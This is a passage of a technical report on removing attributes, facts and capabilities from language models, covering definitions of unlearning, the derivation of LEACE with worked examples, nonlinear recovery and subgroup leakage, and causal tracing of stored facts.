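# Attributes, facts and capabilities as targets of removal from language models

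## The three targets and the words used for them

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Along with grammar and general knowledge, it picks up material that its developers or others don't want it to have, such as private details about living people, passages from copyrighted books, associations between gender and occupation, and information that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the text that contains this material usually costs too much, so researchers look for ways to remove the material from a trained model and leave the rest unchanged.

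Early work on this problem responded mostly to European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though whether that right covers data in a trained model is still in dispute. The aims have since widened, and the literature has grown fast. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found 810 papers on one preprint server by early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

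These papers use the words "erasing", "forgetting" and "unlearning" for three different targets. Some remove an attribute, such as gender, from the numbers a model computes while it reads. Others remove a fact, and still others try to remove a capability, such as writing working code.

### Weights, representations and probes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They stay fixed while people use the model. Text enters in small pieces called tokens and passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the lists of numbers it receives into new lists. Such a list, or vector, is a representation of the text at that layer, also called an "embedding", "hidden state" or "activation". The model computes new representations for each text. BERT-base, an early Google language model still used in many experiments, has twelve layers and represents each token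 with 768 numbers.

Nobody can interpret 768 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe. They collect representations of many texts with known labels (written about a man, written about a woman), fit a simple predictor to them, and test it on texts it has not seen. If the probe does better than always guessing the most common label, the representations carry information about the label. But even an untrained network preserves some trace of the words in its input, so *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) counts gender as encoded at a layer only where it is markedly easier to extract than from the same network with random weights. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

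A researcher can remove something from a model by changing its representations or its weights. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, fit a formula to labelled examples and apply it to the representations as the model computes them. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train small additional matrices that shift the weights of some early layers. The choice matters most once other people have a copy of the model, because they can skip the step that edits the representations and get the original back. An edit to the weights is part of the copy, although further training can change the weights again. Other methods change neither the representations nor the weights. Some of those surveyed in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to keep a matter confidential,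 and some block or alter the output.

### A biography, Marie Curie, and the writing of biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) asked whether one can still tell if a short online biography describes a man or a woman after the name and pronouns are removed. Their reason was practical. They had gathered 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation, as recruiting software might. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones.

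De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", drew a sample with as many women as men in each of 21 occupations, and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. A classifier that used only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but so many others correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the problem to blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the player but the sound of their shoes can still hint at their gender.

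An attribute is a labelled property of the input, like the gender that a probe can predict from the vector of such a biography. The model needs no prior information about the person. The label determines what counts as successful removal, and labels can be rough. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred a binary gender from pronouns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) erases gender from representations of the same biographies in four language models. It also erases "race" from representations of tweets, but the race label is a proxy based on dialect, so the erasure removes the trace of that proxy, whatever it captures.

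The fact that Marie Curie was a woman has a subject (Marie Curie), a relation (gender) and an object (woman). A model can produce this fact without being given text about Curie, because training stored the association in its weights.

Writing a sound biography from notes is a capability. Give a model a page of jottings about someone it has never encountered, and it has to pick out what matters, put events in order, keep the pronouns consistent and invent nothing. No single sentence in the training data contains this ability, and asking the model to repeat something is no test of it. The test is a new set of notes. (A capability also differs from a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in some way. A model that hardly ever writes insults may be perfectly able to.)

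Removing an attribute, a fact or a capability can leave the other two intact. Erasing gender from the vector of every biography does not change the model's weights, including whatever in them links Curie to "woman". Deleting the fact about Curie leaves gender just as easy to read from the vectors of other people's biographies. A model could lose both and still write well from notes, since the notes can supply what it needs. Conversely, a model that can recite everything about Curie may write a bad biography of her. A method built for one target may still work on another, but success on the first is not evidence of this without a separate argument.

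### What "concept" means in different papers

The literature makes that step look shorter than it is, because it uses the word "concept" for several different things.

In *LEACE*, a concept is a labelled variable such as gender or part of speech. It is erased when no predictor of a specified kind can recover it from the representations better than a constant guess. Gandikota and colleagues, whose method is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), use the word for a broad body of knowledge such as biosecurity. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a person or event together with every subject-relation-object triplet in which it appears, and leaves procedural knowledge to future work.

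Papers can mean different things by "concept" even when they use the same example. Gandikota and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues both treat Harry Potter as a concept. In their ELM experiment, Gandikota and colleagues represent him with 3,000 passages from the novels and test the model with multiple-choice questions. In Yamashita and colleagues' triplet scheme, he is one entity with relations attached. The model should not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, or "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied. Bogen and colleagues use the word most broadly. Their category of "higher-order concepts" includes Marie Curie, basketball, justice, Cubism and mathematical reasoning, and they concede that its boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

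In a headline, "concept erasure" may therefore refer to removing information about a gender label, a fictional wizard or most of a scientific field. From here on, "attribute" means the labelled variable, and "attribute erasure" means what most papers on removing such variables call concept erasure. "Body of knowledge" means a domain such as virology, with its many related facts and explanations.

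### Unlearning in the strict sense

"Unlearning" has a similar problem. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to solve it by reserving the term for one precise meaning.

Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence should disappear, and the retain set R is the rest. The reference is the result of training a new model from scratch on R alone. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the reference is a distribution over possible models. A procedure achieves exact unlearning if it takes the model trained on D and produces models with that same distribution.

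Hardly any method for large models can promise this, so most work relaxes it. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below a stated tolerance. The distance may compare weights, or it may compare answers to a set of prompts. One common version comes from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

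Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If both are small, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

The definition has some consequences that people who want things forgotten may not like. If R contains the same information in other words, the retrained model will still have it, and a correctly unlearned model should have it too. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data included no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he appears. It can still produce Mickey Mouse. In the other direction, if some skill came only from F, strict unlearning requires the skill to go as well, however useful it is. (Yoon and colleagues call skills of this sort "derived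 capabilities".)

### The looser uses

Much of what papers on language models call unlearning aims at something else. Yoon and colleagues sort the other uses by intent, and allow that one system may combine several:

- Suppressing likelihood. The developer trains the model so that certain answers become improbable. The plainest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set.
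- Obfuscating representations. The developer pushes the model's internal vectors towards noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up, so that its answers become unreliable.
- Editing knowledge. A new association overwrites the old one, and the model gives a different answer.
- Refusing. The model learns to reply that it does not know.
- Intervening at the time of use. Filters, added instructions or limits on the choice of words keep the material out of the output, while the weights stay the same.

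Researchers disagree about how to classify some methods. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress its expression, and they count gradient ascent as removal. Yoon and colleagues count it as suppression. The two surveys use different criteria. Gradient ascent reverses the training step, so it is plausibly an attempt at removal, but there is no general guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model. Ren and colleagues themselves report findings that many removal methods may in practice work like suppression. Whether a method offers such a guarantee seems a better guide than its intent to whether the target has been removed.

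The looser uses also change what a forget set is. In the strict sense, it is a known part of the training data. For biosecurity, Gandikota and colleagues instead use 5,000 text samples of at most 700 characters each to represent a subject the model may have learned from many other texts. Their retain set is likewise a sample of text representing what should stay. Nothing guarantees that such samples cover the subject. For a capability such as arithmetic, it is even harder to say which texts would cover it, or which part of the training data taught it to the model.

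Attribute erasure does not fit either sense well. It uses labelled examples rather than a forget set, and it is judged by whether the attribute can still be predicted better than by a constant guess, rather than by comparison with a retrained model.

### Two benchmarks under one name

The confusion also affects how removal is scored. TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 fictional people with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, has a defined forget set and a retrained reference model. Its main measure uses the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones, and tests statistically whether the unlearned and retrained models differ. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, and a method does well if the model's accuracy drops. It has no training subset that defines what to remove and no retrained model for comparison. As Yoon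 and colleagues point out, TOFU tests whether a model resembles one that never saw the data, whereas WMDP tests whether performance in a domain has fallen.

A low score on questions about the removed data does not always mean that a model behaves like one retrained without that data. A retrained model may still get some questions partly right, from general knowledge or a sensible guess, so the lowest possible score is not always the correct one. A model that refuses every question would share almost no wording with the reference answers. Many papers would score this as excellent forgetting, even though the model would behave nothing like a retrained one. Several later papers use TOFU but drop the retrained reference, so the benchmark's name alone does not show which standard a paper applies.

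One reply is that the wide use of "unlearning" is too well established to undo, and that adding qualifiers would be enough. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline. That seems right, so this report uses "unlearning" in its wide sense and "strict unlearning" when the standard is a retrained model.

### An ordering by difficulty

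Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that some targets are harder to remove than others. They call removing the effect of specific training examples "relatively straightforward". They consider general knowledge harder to remove because it may come from many examples at once. The hardest cases are knowledge that is harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and knowledge that combines with other abilities to produce complex behaviour. For example, basic language understanding and reasoning together allow a model to solve problems that no training example contained.

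Their explanation concerns how easily each target can be traced to training data. A developer can point to a training example and, with some effort, trace knowledge that many documents share, but a capability arises from several competencies at once and has no obvious list of sources. Barez and colleagues also claim that knowledge is typically localised within the model, whereas capabilities draw on many pieces of knowledge and so spread through the weights. A capability might then survive the loss of any one piece, or re-form from pieces that look harmless on their own.

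This argument rests on examples and a plausible account of how models work, without a measured comparison between the levels. Its lowest step is also harder than it sounds. Bogen and colleagues stress that a developer can delete an example cleanly from a dataset but not from a trained model, where its influence mixes with everything else. The ordering also doesn't separate the difficulty of specifying exactly what to remove from the difficulty of removing it, and it leaves out attributes.

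Still, experiments can test the ordering. If it is right, facts should be easier than skills to locate and delete, and a skill should survive the deletion of related facts. The ordering would be less plausible if single facts were as hard to locate as skills, or if some skill occupied a small part of the weights that a developer could remove without much other damage.

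## Erasing an attribute encoded in a representation

That ordering leaves out attributes, although researchers can prove more about removing them than about removing facts or capabilities. For one version of the problem, a formula provably removes the attribute and takes seconds to compute. The proof depends on defining the problem very narrowly, so this section starts with that definition.

### What counts as erased

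We can only say whether gender has been erased from a model after specifying a layer, a distribution of inputs, a label and a class of predictors. For example, we might choose BERT's last layer and the short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. When we run the model on a randomly drawn biography, the representation at that layer is a random vector, X, and the biography's gender label is a random variable, Z. The class of predictors contains the rules that someone might use to guess Z from X. An eraser fitted to this X is not guaranteed to remove gender from BERT's sixth layer, or from its representations of tweets.

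Most of the theory concerns linear predictors. For each class, such a predictor multiplies every number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise a loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE*, define the goal as follows: X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. (A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two penalties. Squared error and the usual loss of logistic regression both qualify.)

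### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues prove that X linearly guards Z exactly when every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z. If Z consists of classes, each coded as a 0/1 indicator, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero only if each class's mean equals the overall mean. Zero covariance is therefore equivalent to all classes having the same mean vector.

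If all classes have the same mean vector, a linear predictor can do no better at predicting the attribute than a constant, provided the loss is convex. The predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean vector. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. When the class means coincide, this output is the same for every class, so the predictor's overall loss is at least that of a constant predictor.

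The proof of the converse is by contradiction. Suppose the means for men and women differ in some coordinate. If we add a weight on that coordinate to the best constant predictor, the slope of the logistic-regression loss at zero weight is zero only if the means agree. Since they differ, a small weight of the right sign lowers the loss, so the constant predictor was not the best available.

"Better than a constant guess" refers here to expected loss, so a linear classifier can still beat a constant guess on accuracy. For example, a representation could be a single number that equals 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the rest. Its mean is zero for both groups, so it linearly guards gender. Yet the rule "positive means woman" is right 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers only convex losses, and the error rate is not one. Logistic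 regression trained in the usual way would learn to predict a constant and miss the rule, but a direct search for a threshold would find it.

### Deriving the eraser

The edit should equalise the means while changing the vectors as little as possible, since replacing every vector with zeros would equalise them too. Belrose and colleagues consider edits of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Since Cov(PX + b, Z) = P · Cov(X, Z), such an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. Among the edits that meet this condition, they look for the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), takes three steps.

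1. Whiten. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. Project. The columns of W · Cov(X, Z) span the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto these directions, and use it to isolate the part of the vector that lies along them.
3. Unwhiten. Convert that part back to the original coordinates with W⁻¹ and subtract it from x.

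In one line:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − μ)

Whitening makes the edit minimal. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and the eraser has to drop those that covary with the label. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, adjusting the remaining weights can't make up for any of the loss, so the best choice is to leave them alone. The same formula minimises the change under every distance that comes from an inner product, so there is no need to choose among these distances.

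A small case shows the arithmetic. Let two classes be equally likely, with mean vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the total covariance matrix be

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The overall mean is (0, 0). With Z coded as +1 and −1, Cov(X, Z) = (1, 0). The whitening matrix is roughly [[0.79, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.79]], so the direction to remove becomes (0.79, −0.21). Whitening turns the point (2, 1) into (1.37, 0.37), whose component along that direction is 1.5 times (0.79, −0.21). Undoing the whitening turns that component into (1.5, 0). Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (0.5, 1).

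For a general point, the same steps give

P = [[0, 1/2], [0, 1]], so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂/2, x₂).

The covariance with Z is now P · (1, 0) = (0, 0), and both class means have moved to the origin. Only the mean of x₁ depends on the label, so the eraser replaces x₁ with the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. The slope of that prediction is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, or 1/2. Setting x₁ to zero would also have guarded the label, but with a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

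The same example shows why deleting the direction that a probe uses is not enough. The least-squares probe for Z weights the coordinates in proportion to (2, −1), because subtracting some of x₂ cancels noise in x₁. Deleting that direction moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), which still differ, so a new probe will detect the difference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the same problem in trained models. Deleting a probe's direction did not remove the information the probe had read, but after the experimenters erased the whole subspace, none of the linear probes they fitted could recover it.

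### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies. They represented each text by the vector that the last layer of a frozen BERT model computes for a marker at the start of the text, a common stand-in for the whole text. They compared LEACE with two older methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. RLACE trains a probe and a projection against each other. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction by logistic regression to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

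Erasure slightly reduced the accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The measure of bias was the gap between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the classifier correctly identified, combined across professions as a root mean square. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. After the classifier was refitted on the erased vectors, however, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158.

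This rebound is consistent with the theorem. The gap compares men and women who share a profession, while linear guardedness equalises their average representations across all professions combined, so achieving it need not narrow the gap.

In practice, the formula uses means and covariances estimated from labelled examples, so the guarantee holds exactly for those examples and only approximately for new ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on photographs of faces, with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. It scored a linear probe by the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and 0.538 to 0.554 on average on new faces. This remaining signal is small, and theory suggests that it shrinks as the fitting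 sample grows relative to the number of dimensions in the vector.

### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

An attribute erased at one layer can reappear in later ones. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), applying LEACE after the model's first block of layers reduced the share of variance in a numerical property that a linear probe could explain from 0.903 to about zero. Right after the attention step of the next block, the share was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the untouched model. The measurements don't establish how the information returned, but the next block, which is nonlinear, may have turned traces that a linear probe could not detect into ones that it could.

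Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, each to the vectors produced with all earlier erasers applied. An eraser fitted to a later layer of the unedited model would not match its input, because edits at earlier layers change what that layer receives.

They used the method to test how much language models rely on part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on). They studied the 2023 versions of LLaMA, from Meta, and Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI. For each family they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, with part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger, and evaluated on another 4.2 million. They measured prediction quality in average bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For comparison they also erased random subspaces of the same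 size and ran spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that also achieves linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates.

| Model (2023) | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
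| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

A predictor that uses only token frequencies would need 2.90 bits on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than this predictor.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information in linear form. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size is less certain. SAL removes the same linear information and does far more damage, so much of that damage must come from disrupting other information. LEACE may also cause some of this disruption. Random erasure is a lenient control, because the directions that track part of speech probably carry other useful information about words, which random directions mostly don't. Belrose and colleagues call for tests with narrower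 attributes, and for checks that the edited model's behaviour changes as expected.

An experiment with BERT shows how much a conclusion can depend on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from one layer at a time. This barely changed predictions in the early layers and harmed them most at layer 11 of 12. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. But INLP had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions by then, while LEACE had deleted only 17, so the INLP result may have had little to do with part of speech.

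### Recovery by nonlinear predictors

Classes with equal means can still differ in any other way. In the worked case, x₂ could always be 0 in one class and be 2 or −2 equally often in the other, which fits the means and covariance matrix given above. After erasure, the first class is at (0, 0) and the second is split between (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The means are now equal, but checking whether x₂ is far from zero still separates the classes perfectly.

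Nonlinear probes can also recover an erased attribute from real representations. On the photographs of faces, a linear probe scored at most 0.554 after LEACE, but a small neural network that He and colleagues trained on the same erased vectors scored between 0.863 and 0.903. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) report a similar result for text. They tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three attributes: gender in the biographies, sycophancy, and whether a response is safe. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the erased attribute about 18 percentage points more accurately, on average, than always guessing the most common label.

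Their own method, manifold-aware concept erasure or MANCE, starts from the idea that the vectors a model produces for natural text fill only a thin, curved region of the space. An edit that stays in this region should do less harm to other information. MANCE works in rounds:

- Train a small neural network to predict the attribute, and compute for each vector the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
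- Find the nearest neighbours of the vector among the original, unedited representations, and work out the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
- Keep only the part of the edit that lies along those directions, and limit its size to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours.
- Retrain the network every eight rounds, because each edit removes the easiest clue and a fresh network may find another.

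The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a second formula that removes the largest difference between the classes' covariances. The example with x₂ has this kind of difference.

Avitan and colleagues compared methods under a limit on damage, measured by how well a probe could still predict one other attribute, such as profession when the target was gender. With at most one point of damage, MANCE++ left a leak of 1.6 points, meaning that the target could be predicted that much better than by always guessing the majority class, though only 33 of the 39 combinations of model and attribute stayed within the limit. With three points allowed, the average leak was 0.0 in 37 combinations. Gender was the hardest attribute to erase. MANCE++ reduced it to chance in 3 of 13 models at one point of damage and in 12 of 13 at five points, while Obliviator, the strongest earlier method,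 did so in none. A variant without the restriction to natural directions left a leak of 6 to 10 points, so the restriction seems to matter.

These results are good, but they were measured with only one kind of small network, and Avitan and colleagues say the results do not guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable. They also appear to have chosen each method's best round using the same test data they used for the reported score, which probably makes every method that works in rounds look better than it is.

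Simai and colleagues aim for a theorem instead. They train an encoder, which turns a vector x into a code, and a decoder, which receives the code together with the attribute's value and tries to rebuild x. The training loss adds two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · dependence between code and attribute

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures the dependence between the code T and the attribute Z, is zero only if the two are fully independent, so that no predictor can recover Z from T better than by guessing. The decoder is given Z separately, so T doesn't need to contain it, but T must contain everything else needed to reconstruct the input X. The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and T is independent of Z, then I(X; T) = H(X | Z). This means that T retains all the information in X beyond what Z supplies, which is the most that any code independent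 of Z can retain.

The theorem describes an ideal outcome but does not show that training reaches it. It also assumes that the rest of the content is statistically independent of the attribute, which is false in the biographies because profession and gender are correlated. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in a simulation they found that small departures from independence did correspondingly small harm.

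On BERT's vectors for the biographies, their method reduced gender prediction to about 56%, which they treat as roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. The advantage over Obliviator held for three other language models, although gender prediction was still at 63% for one, a LLaMA model. Neither this method nor MANCE has been used as a baseline for the other, and the two experiments used different models and limits, so the results don't show which is better. MANCE returns an edited vector of the original kind, which the next layer could take as input, while the code is better suited to a separate classifier.

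Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arise, no tractable method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the attribute without ruining the representation. In the worst case, the representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. The newer results don't refute this conjecture, since one set is empirical and the other assumes ideal conditions. Belrose and colleagues also wondered whether a network that keeps training with LEACE in place might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that it can, at least in image classifiers, where the covariances still revealed the attribute.

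### Leakage through a later classifier

Even if the erased vectors are used only by a linear classifier for another task, its answers can sometimes reveal the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that this depends on how many different answers the classifier can give. They study log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does.

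With two possible answers, the protection carries over. A predictor that guesses gender from the classifier's answer, combined with the classifier, amounts to a single linear rule applied to the vector. If no such rule could recover gender before, the combination can't either. (The proof covers a simplified family of models that output only two probability values.)

Linear erasure can fail to keep gender out of a classifier's answers when the classifier has more than two to choose from. For example, suppose a representation has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, with women in the upper right and lower left and men in the other two. Both genders have their mean at the centre, and no straight line separates them. A classifier with four answers can still learn to name the quadrant, which determines the gender. Its scores are all linear, but choosing the highest one is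 not a linear operation.

To see whether this happens with real vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues guarded BERT's vectors for the biographies with RLACE and then deliberately trained classifiers to leak gender. These classifiers needed only four to eight possible answers to recover it almost completely. Ordinary classifiers that told apart two professions leaked far less. The experiment therefore shows that a leaky classifier exists, but not that one trained for another purpose would leak as much. It still undermines researchers' argument that a language model's final layer, being linear, cannot recover an erased attribute, because that layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

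### Leakage within subgroups

The remaining gap concerns people who already know something. Let W be a label that the user of the representation is allowed to predict, such as profession, and let W be associated with the attribute Z. He and colleagues split the covariance that LEACE removes into a part within the groups of W and a part between them:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

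Here q is the share of cases with W = 1. For each group, c is the covariance of X and Z within it, ρ is the share with Z = 1, and μ is the mean vector. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If the groups differ in both their mean vectors and how common the attribute is, the last term is not zero. The within-group covariance terms must then cancel it, so at least one group has a nonzero covariance. When the attribute is more common in one group than the other, an eraser that linearly guards it overall and keeps a linear signal for the task therefore leaves it linearly readable within at least one group.

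In an invented example, half the biographies are of nurses, 80% of them women, and half are of surgeons, 20% of them women. After erasure, one coordinate averages −0.4 for female nurses, −1.6 for male nurses, 1.6 for female surgeons and 0.4 for male surgeons. The overall average is 0 for both women and men, so the coordinate guards gender. But within each profession, women average 1.2 higher than men. Profession has also become harder to read from the coordinate in the most typical cases, since female nurses and male surgeons are now only 0.8 apart.

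Stronger erasure doesn't solve this. He and colleagues prove that even a representation fully independent of Z must reveal something about Z within groups that share a value of W, provided it is still informative about W and the two labels are associated. This can also happen when the labels are not associated. If W and Z are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match, it reveals nothing about Z on its own, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

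He and colleagues looked for the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The best attacker who knew the diagnosis detected the tube with a score of 0.870 (0.5 is guessing) before LEACE and 0.771 after it. A linear attacker's score fell from 0.822 to 0.606. LEACE thus left the tube detectable, and it also made the diagnosis much harder to predict, lowering a linear classifier's score from 0.907 to 0.731.

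A routine audit would have missed it. An attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, which is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would allow, so the erased vectors appear to add nothing.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, uses the same formula but removes the covariance with Z within each group of W, and does not guard Z overall. It left about as much leakage within the groups, 0.767, and brought the linear classifier for the diagnosis back up to 0.865. On the faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the overall gain for the task was not statistically significant. The experiments used image models, but the algebra applies to any vectors, including those of a language model. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, reduce the damage to the task in a different way. They transform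 the representation so that the unwanted attribute and the task share less information before erasing the attribute. Across their datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

Whether to guard an attribute overall or within groups depends on the purpose. Someone who wants men and women to have equal average scores needs to guard the attribute overall. A hospital that shares data for one diagnosis, and accepts whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the attribute, is better off guarding it within groups.

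### Why the method suits this target

LEACE needs a label for every example because it uses the covariance between representations and labels. Attributes such as gender and part of speech are either already labeled or can be labeled by an automatic tagger. A capability has no comparable label on each input, which is one reason for the later doubts about whether these results carry over to capabilities. The number of classes also limits how much LEACE has to remove. An attribute with k classes has at most k − 1 directions of covariance, so erasing a binary attribute removes one of BERT's 768 dimensions.

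A least-squares edit also suits the purpose. A firm that sorts biographies by profession wants to remove gender and keep the rest, which is the goal the edit formalizes. If the firm computes the vectors itself and feeds them to a linear classifier with two outcomes, the class of predictors the theorem covers is close to the one the firm will use. The match is much worse if the firm publishes the vectors, because outsiders can then train any predictors they like.

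Because the target is so well defined, the search for erasers can also be automated. In d_model's forum post *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*, language-model agents were asked to invent better erasers under fixed experimental conditions. Some of the erasers they found worked better than LEACE against nonlinear probes, with edits just as small.

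## Deleting a stored fact

LEACE can remove gender from the vector of a biography because the clues were in the biography's text. A question about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't contain the year. The model gets 1975 from its weights, so deleting the fact means changing the weights. No method for doing this has a proof like LEACE's.

### The cleanest case

A fact here is an association between a subject, a relation and an object. A model knows the fact if it can supply the object when a prompt gives the subject and relation. The association has a direction. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-style models store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

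Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise condition for deletion. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after training, which depend on Y, and let U be the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, someone who inspects the unlearned weights learns nothing about the answer. This is stricter than making the model answer wrongly. If a model reliably avoids 1948, anyone who notices the avoidance can work out the right year.

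The condition is easiest to apply to a fact that is arbitrary, independent of other facts and rarely stated. If the model can guess the fact from general knowledge, a correct answer doesn't show that it still stores the fact. If other facts imply it, deleting it alone may achieve nothing, as discussed in the next section. If thousands of texts state it in different words, no forget set will contain them all. A stranger's driving-licence number is close to ideal, while the capital of France is a bad candidate because countless texts state it and many more imply it.

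### How a transformer recalls a fact

All the language models in this section are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector already there:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

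Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which of these vectors matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, they record every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

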